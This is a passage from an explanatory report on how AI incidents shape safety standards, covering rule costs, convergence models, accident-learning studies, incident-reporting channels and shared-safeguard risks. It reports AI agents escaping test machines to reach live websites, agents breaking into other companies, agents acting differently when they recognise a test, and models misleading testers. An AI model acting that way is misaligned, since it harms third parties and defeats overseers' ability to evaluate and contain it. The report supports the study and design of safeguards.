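The main objection to revising standards from incidents is that each vivid event adds a requirement and hardly anyone removes one. The burden grows until people start skipping steps, including useful ones. A company can also overreact before anyone writes a rule. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations unable to see how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more systems than necessary. When the suspended systems are safety tests, as at Trajectory Labs, a long suspension also stops people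 from finding other flaws.

There is good evidence that old rules are hard to remove. McCray and colleagues recount that the four US administrations from Carter's to Clinton's all told agencies to review their existing regulations. Only the 1992 effort under George H. W. Bush left a public record of what agencies had done, and one of his advisers later struggled to name specific changes that resulted. In a 2002 programme, the public nominated 71 rules for reconsideration, and agencies had to defend 23 of them in writing. The government had apparently abandoned the programme by 2004.

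One reply is to compare a rule's cost with its expected savings before adopting it. Suppose a second person must check the machine used in each of 500 tests a year, and each check takes two hours. At €80 an hour, the checks cost €80,000 a year. If they prevent four stray connections a year, and 1% of those would have led to an accident costing €1 million, the expected saving is €40,000 and the rule isn't worth adopting. If an accident would cost €5 million, the expected saving rises to €200,000, which justifies the rule. Nobody knows the cost of an accident that precisely, so the comparison rarely settles whether to adopt a rule, but it does encourage people to look for a cheaper version. Checking only the 50 machines that need an outside connection would cost €8,000 and might prevent nearly as many accidents, provided that the other 450 have no outside connection by default.

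If a rule has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must justify it, but the reviews create work. A standard with 40 requirements that each expire after two years needs an average of 20 reviews a year, and overworked staff will probably renew most of the requirements without reading them. It would make more sense to use expiry dates only for temporary orders and for costly requirements based on a single event.

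The third reply, removing rules that fail, requires a way to recognise failure. If no agent has reached a live site for three years, the rule on test machines may be working, or agents may no longer be trying. Evaluators could find out which by replaying old incidents without the rule in a sealed environment, or by exempting a few low-risk tests from it and watching them closely. If agents stay within their limits without the rule, the standards body has a reason to drop it. The body would be wise to keep a record of the event that led to the rule, so that anyone who proposes it again knows why it was adopted and later removed.

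## What makes many organisations converge on the same revision?

In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on Concorde. Air France, the only other airline that flew the aircraft, had not made those changes when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) mentions the case as a sign that airlines learn unequally even under heavy regulation. Far more developers, evaluators and governments deal with AI agents, and they have less in common, so a good revision by one may never reach the rest.

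Convergence means that organisations' security rules become more alike as they revise them. This can happen because they follow the same evidence, which should also improve the rules. It can also happen because they copy one another or obey the same order, in which case the revised rules are only as good as the rules they copied or the order they obeyed.

### Agreeing on the event, the outcome or the safeguard

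Suppose three evaluators learn that the hotel-booking agent reached a live website from a test machine. They could agree on any of the following:

- what happened: the machine had an internet connection that nobody had approved, and the agent used it;
- the required outcome: no agent under test may reach a system whose owner has not consented;
- the exact safeguard: every test machine starts without a connection.

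Evaluators that agree on the facts may still want different outcomes. One may think a rejected booking request is harmless and accept a few each year. Evaluators that want the same outcome may also choose different safeguards. One might disconnect its machines, another might let them reach only approved addresses, and a third might build sealed copies of the websites it needs. Regulators likewise knew the same basic facts about the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes but disagreed at first on whether to ground the other aircraft.

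These disagreements need different remedies. Investigators with access to the logs can settle what happened. To choose an outcome, organisations have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which they can't work out from more logs. Engineers can compare safeguards by testing them.

### A model of catching up

In an illustrative model, each organisation's protocol has a numerical level of strictness, and the evidence justifies a certain level. In each round of revision, an organisation closes a share *a* of the gap between the two levels.

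Suppose two evaluators have protocols at 2 and 10, and the evidence supports 12. If each closes half of its gap to 12 every round (a = 0.5), they move to 7 and 11, then to 9.5 and 11.5, then to 10.75 and 11.75. The spread between them falls from 8 to 1 in three rounds because they see the same evidence, even though they never talk to each other.

If two evaluators each see only their own incidents, the evidence may support a level of 8 at one and 12 at the other. They will then settle 4 apart and stay there. Revising faster doesn't close the gap, because each evaluator reaches its own level sooner.

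The required level probably keeps rising as AI agents gain abilities. If it rises by g each round and an organisation closes a fraction a of its gap at each revision, the organisation ends up trailing by g/a just before each revision, because at that distance it closes exactly g. For g = 1, an evaluator with a = 0.5 trails by 2 and one with a = 0.25 trails by 4. The two therefore stay 2 apart, even though both see all the evidence and keep revising.

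That gap is a poor measure of safety. If the slower evaluator raised its share to 0.4, it would trail what the evidence calls for by 2.5, and the gap would shrink to 0.5. If the faster one instead closed its whole distance every round, it would trail by 1 and the gap would grow to 3, yet nobody would be less safe. If both closed a quarter of the distance, their protocols would end up identical, but each would be 4 below that level.

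A real protocol has many parts, a stricter one isn't always safer, and people can interpret the same evidence differently. But the model does distinguish organisations that lack each other's evidence from organisations that act on it slowly, which look alike from outside.

### When organisations copy one another

The evaluators above respond to evidence, but in a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, members of a group respond to one another. Each member repeatedly replaces its view with a weighted average of everyone's views, including its own. If A gives weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to itself, B and C, its new view is w₁A + w₂B + w₃C, where the weights add up to one.

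The group reaches a consensus under fairly mild conditions. Each member's view must reach everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, as *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination* (2013) explains. Influence must also not run in a fixed cycle. For example, two members who each fully adopt the other's view will swap positions forever. According to *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023), the consensus is a weighted average of the members' initial views.

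That average does not depend on who was right. Three companies with protocols at 2, 4 and 12 that give one another equal weight will all move to 6 in one round, even if the evidence supports 10. The strictest company will have halved its standard, yet outsiders might take the agreement for the industry's considered judgement.

Some members of a group may never change their position. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives an example in which one member listens to two stubborn ones. If the stubborn members stay at 2 and 10 and have equal influence, the third ends up at 6, wherever it began. If there is a single stubborn member whom everybody follows, the whole group ends up at that member's position. A dominant regulator or developer could have this effect, which is helpful only if its rule is good. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in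 social networks* (2010), members update their views through random encounters, and when stubborn members disagree, the others keep changing their views and disagreeing.

Real organisations are more likely to resist partially, because their contracts, equipment and laws suit their old rules. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, an extension of DeGroot's, includes this resistance by letting members keep some attachment to their starting view. Suppose two organisations start at 2 and 10, and each gives half its weight to its starting view and half to the current average of the two. They end up at 4 and 8. Talking has halved their disagreement, but more talks under the same conditions won't reduce it further.

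*Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination* criticises models that can explain lasting disagreement only by cutting off the flow of information between groups. That criticism is fair for people in general, but assuming such a cutoff is fairly realistic for AI incidents, because confidentiality rules and closed memberships are meant to stop incident reports from passing between groups.

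### Learning from somebody else's accident

Both models assume that organisations adjust to what they learn. Several studies of accidents have tested whether they do, and whether they learn from other organisations' failures.

Haunschild and Sullivan used US accident investigators' records of 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 airlines between 1983 and 1997. Coders sorted the causes into 23 categories, and an index measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. An airline whose events all had the same single cause scored zero. Haunschild and Sullivan then checked whether airlines with more varied causes later had fewer events, allowing for size, age, profits and the number of earlier events.

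An increase of one standard deviation in the variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of about four. An executive gave an example of how variety might help. One of his airline's accidents happened after a pilot took off without de-icing, and another after mechanics forgot to put covers back on the engines. When the airline looked for a connection, it found that pressure to depart on time had contributed to both. If both accidents had involved de-icing, it might simply have blamed the pilots.

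The benefit depended on the kind of airline. Specialists, which flew one or a few types of aircraft, learned from the variety in their own events but did not improve as the industry gained experience. Generalists showed the opposite pattern. Industry experience was measured as the total distance all airlines had flown, so it also reflects better technology and regulation. Still, airlines with the same regulator seem to have improved for different reasons. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists may face more pressure from regulators and have departments that analyse industry data. A small AI evaluator such as Trajectory Labs probably has neither, so it might close little of the gap however good the published evidence is.

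*Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) examined the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its target, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. If AI companies behave similarly, those with incident rates near their targets will mostly study their own incidents and may pay little attention to reports that other companies share voluntarily.

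*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the same industry and years, distinguished four ways to learn. A railroad could analyse its own accidents, imitate another railroad's response to an accident, adopt an outside agency's recommendations after a particular accident, or follow new regulation based on accident patterns across the industry. Railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, and they did so through outside recommendations and regulation. *No Firm Is an Island* similarly found that, in a worldwide sample of large airlines from 1981 to 2011, the strength and activity of monitoring by industry-wide bodies influenced how fast airlines learned from failure.

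Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, examined a third setting, space launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failures faded more slowly. If the same is true of AI development, a careful developer with few failures of its own would have much to gain from other developers' reports. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) notes that launch failures are high-profile and hard to conceal. AI companies, however, can keep many of their failures private.

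### A method that finds learning in random numbers

These results may be less reliable than they look. Many such studies predict each outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method on 1,000 sets of random data, each containing 1,000 events that each have a 1% chance of failure. The data involve no learning, yet the method usually finds a statistically significant effect.

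Part of the reason is that a run of successes ends when the next failure occurs. Among all the events with three earlier failures, for example, the one that fails is always the last, when the number of past successes is highest. The regression therefore estimates that successes make failure more likely and, as a result, that past failures make it less likely. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* uses a better method on liver transplants and finds no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure.

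It lists the airline study, the 2007 railroad study and the launch study among those with similar methods, but does not rerun their analyses. The criticism seems to apply most to the launch study, because it used running totals of successes and failures. It affects Haunschild and Sullivan's main result less, because that result concerns the variety of causes over three years. But their finding about industry experience uses a running total. That total rises every year, so any other steady improvement could produce the same result.

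The studies give some reason to think that outside investigators and regulators help companies learn from one another, but little to think that publishing a report is enough. The 2025 railroad study is the most relevant to AI, but it covers one country's freight lines, which have far more in common than AI companies do.

### What brings rules closer together?

Several mechanisms can make organisations' rules more alike, and they produce different kinds of agreement:

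| Mechanism | What it helps people agree on | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifiers and definitions | What happened | CVE numbers let vendors and customers recognise the same flaw, but many customers still don't install the fix |
| Joint investigation | What happened, and often the outcome | Railroads seem to have learned from one another mainly through outside recommendations and regulation |
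| Binding deadlines | The outcome, by a date | US agencies fixed flaws with deadlines nine days faster than others, though some of that would have happened anyway |
| Purchasing and insurance terms | The outcome or the safeguard | They can reach companies that no reporting law covers, but buyers and insurers may choose the wrong requirement |
| Mutual recognition | The outcome | One approval can serve several authorities, but so can one mistaken approval |
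| Shared tests | The outcome | They make different safeguards comparable, if the test resembles real use |

In the model, identifiers and investigations replace private evidence with shared evidence. Deadlines mostly make slow organisations close a larger share of the gap. An industry with excellent shared records can therefore still have a permanent gap between its fastest and slowest members.

Purchasing terms and insurance discounts can lead organisations to adopt the same revision without persuading them that it is useful. If isolating test machines costs an evaluator €60,000 a year and earns a €100,000 discount on its insurance, the evaluator will do it even if its engineers think it pointless. But the insurer needs good evidence to set such a discount. With few claims for break-ins by AI agents, it may copy another insurer's terms, which would produce the kind of consensus that DeGroot's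 model describes. Large customers can influence their suppliers in the same way, but they too may copy terms for lack of evidence. FedRAMP has given cloud providers the same December date as federal agencies, which will test how much a buyer's terms can do, but it is too early to know the result.

Mutual recognition means that one authority accepts another's approval instead of repeating the check. California may do something similar by accepting federal rules in place of its own reporting duty. Mutual recognition of certificates requires a common way of checking. Agarwal and Nene find that AI governance is much more developed for fairness than for incident reporting. Standards bodies have written detailed fairness requirements, and India has a national procedure for assessing and rating systems. In 2025, when Agarwal and Nene wrote, incident reporting in most jurisdictions lacked legal duties,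 common categories, systematic procedures and certification. Some laws have followed, but an authority that wanted to accept another country's incident-reporting certificate would still have little to rely on.

### AI definitions are closer than the channels

Official definitions of an AI incident are more alike than the disputes over them suggest. The OECD's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues set out, covers the same broad kinds of harm as the EU's Article 73, although the EU mostly requires more severe harm. The World Internet Conference uses nearly the same list but leaves out the environment. New York and California already share a definition.

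This agreement has a drawback, because it extends to leaving out most near misses. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database include them, so it is now mainly the law that leaves them out.

Classifications don't need to converge as much as definitions do. But Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's several classifications to every entry. Researchers who want to compare incidents may find that only some have the label they need.

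Reports of AI security incidents are spread across separate channels. Depending on the event and the company, a developer might report to the EU's AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services, the centres at NIST and the NSA, or an industry scheme such as SAFE. Suppose companies file eight reports of the same fault in one quarter, two through each of four channels. If each channel starts a review only after five reports, none will start one, even though the combined count is above the threshold.

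The channels don't have to merge. DeGroot's condition for consensus is only that each member's views can reach every other member, so it might be enough for each channel to exchange de-identified lessons with one common body. The exchange would have to run both ways, because a channel that sends out lessons but never takes any in is in effect a stubborn member.

In his article on CircleID, Accascina points out that the SAFE proposal admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers" and includes no international public institution. He expects the founding members' categories and working habits to be hard to change after the pilot. He compares this with the management of internet names and addresses, which the US government began to hand to a private-sector-led body in 1998. By his account, that arrangement took about twenty years to gain international legitimacy.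 He proposes that bodies such as the OECD and the UN ask for SAFE's combined lessons and, in return, offer to help make reporting formats compatible.

### Users who belong to no scheme

When a company runs its model on its own servers, it can study the logs, change the model and warn its customers. It can do much less with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the developer of such a model often can't observe incidents, so reporting has to include everyone who supplies or deploys it. They also think laws based on computing power overlook agents, whose danger depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them.

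By early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, hundreds of thousands of agent tools were available, and half of the agents people downloaded could work in unconstrained environments. Many users of these agents will never join an incident scheme, and they may keep an old copy of a model for years after its developer has released a safer one. In the catching-up model, such users close almost none of the gap, so they fall further behind the large developers for as long as the required level rises.

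Mistakes by developers outside the schemes can affect members. An agent that escapes from a hobbyist's computer can attack the same websites as one that escapes from OpenAI. Accascina warns that if lessons stay inside a closed network, open-model developers will keep making mistakes that members already understand, and those mistakes will eventually hurt the members.

Public lessons are necessary here, but users also have to see them. The websites that distribute open-weight models could show a warning on the download page, and the makers of agent software could change its default settings. If a new installation starts without permission to contact outside systems, users benefit from the lesson of the hotel case even if they have never heard of it. A determined user can still grant that permission, so the default protects mainly against carelessness.

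### Rival companies and rival governments

Competition gives companies a reason to watch each other's rules more closely than they watch the evidence. The three companies that averaged their protocols might do so because the strictest one feared losing customers to the others. Under the clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework about competitors with weaker safeguards, one company's low standard can become a reason for another to lower its own.

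Rivalry can also raise standards. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement, and six companies later accepted common deadlines under the White House accord. A company is more likely to accept a burdensome safeguard if it knows that its rivals must adopt one too. Common deadlines help, as does an auditor who can confirm that the others have complied. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives only weak assurance that everyone will meet its deadlines.

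Governments have a similar problem. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced an agreement with China on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The two governments have not even settled on a name for the talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing, in a statement reported by Reuters, calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Such a channel could still be valuable even if the governments agree only on facts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim did not know who was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese officials might have suspected an attack by the US government. A quick message that an agent had escaped from a test, with enough evidence to check the claim, could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Agreeing on safeguards would be harder, because each government might reveal its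 systems' weaknesses to the other and would have to consider that the other was hiding something.

Engineers also learn nothing from a message between governments unless somebody turns it into a lesson and passes it on. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the results are comparable, check one another's commitments, and publish case studies for those with fewer resources. This is sensible advice, but the list of contributors to its own report illustrates how separate the communities are. It includes Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and experts from several European organisations, but none of the American developers whose agents broke into other companies in 2026.

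### One rule, one mistake

Organisations that adopt the same safeguard also share its flaws. Suppose ten evaluators each use a safeguard with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that lets an agent escape. If the ten designs are independent, one will fail on average, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten evaluators use the same design, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten fail together is 10%.

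Variety also helps people notice a flaw. If agents escape at one evaluator but not at the other nine, engineers can compare the set-ups. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines learned more from events with different causes. Evaluators with identical safeguards would tend to fail in the same ways, so they might learn less from their failures.

Practical evidence supports the objection. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Before the 737 MAX crashes, regulators around the world had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the plane. In a smaller example from the AI industry, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had break-ins during tests by the same contractor, Irregular.

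Uniform safeguards also have an advantage, because people can test them more thoroughly. If the ten evaluators worked on one design together and cut the chance of a flaw to 5%, the average number of failures would fall from one to 0.5. The shared design would then do more expected damage only if ten simultaneous failures were more than twenty times as bad as a single one. This is possible if escaped agents can cooperate, or if no unaffected evaluator is left to help. It seems unlikely for a stray booking request, so the shared design would be the better choice in that case.

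A standard can avoid much of this dilemma by specifying the outcome and letting each evaluator choose its safeguards. It could require that no agent under test reach a system whose owner has not consented, and that every evaluator run the same 300 escape attempts. If none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is about 1% per attempt, whether the evaluator disconnected its machines or filtered their traffic. Evaluators would be held to the same result, but because their safeguards could differ, they would be unlikely to share every flaw.

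But a flaw in the test could then mislead everyone. If the test tries only familiar escape routes, all ten evaluators could pass even though their agents have another way out. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as those at Trajectory Labs did when they left a copied website and returned to the real one. Matias and Zhang argue that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Using several testers and changing the attempts from year to year would reduce the danger but make results harder to compare.

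Small evaluators may also prefer a detailed instruction to a required outcome that they must work out how to achieve. A standards body could give them a default safeguard and let others use a different one if it passes the test. It would need to track how many choose the default, because if nearly all of them do, most of the protection that comes from variety is lost. Names, definitions and report forms can be uniform from the start, as long as somebody can correct them, because it makes nobody safer when two authorities use different words for the same escape.
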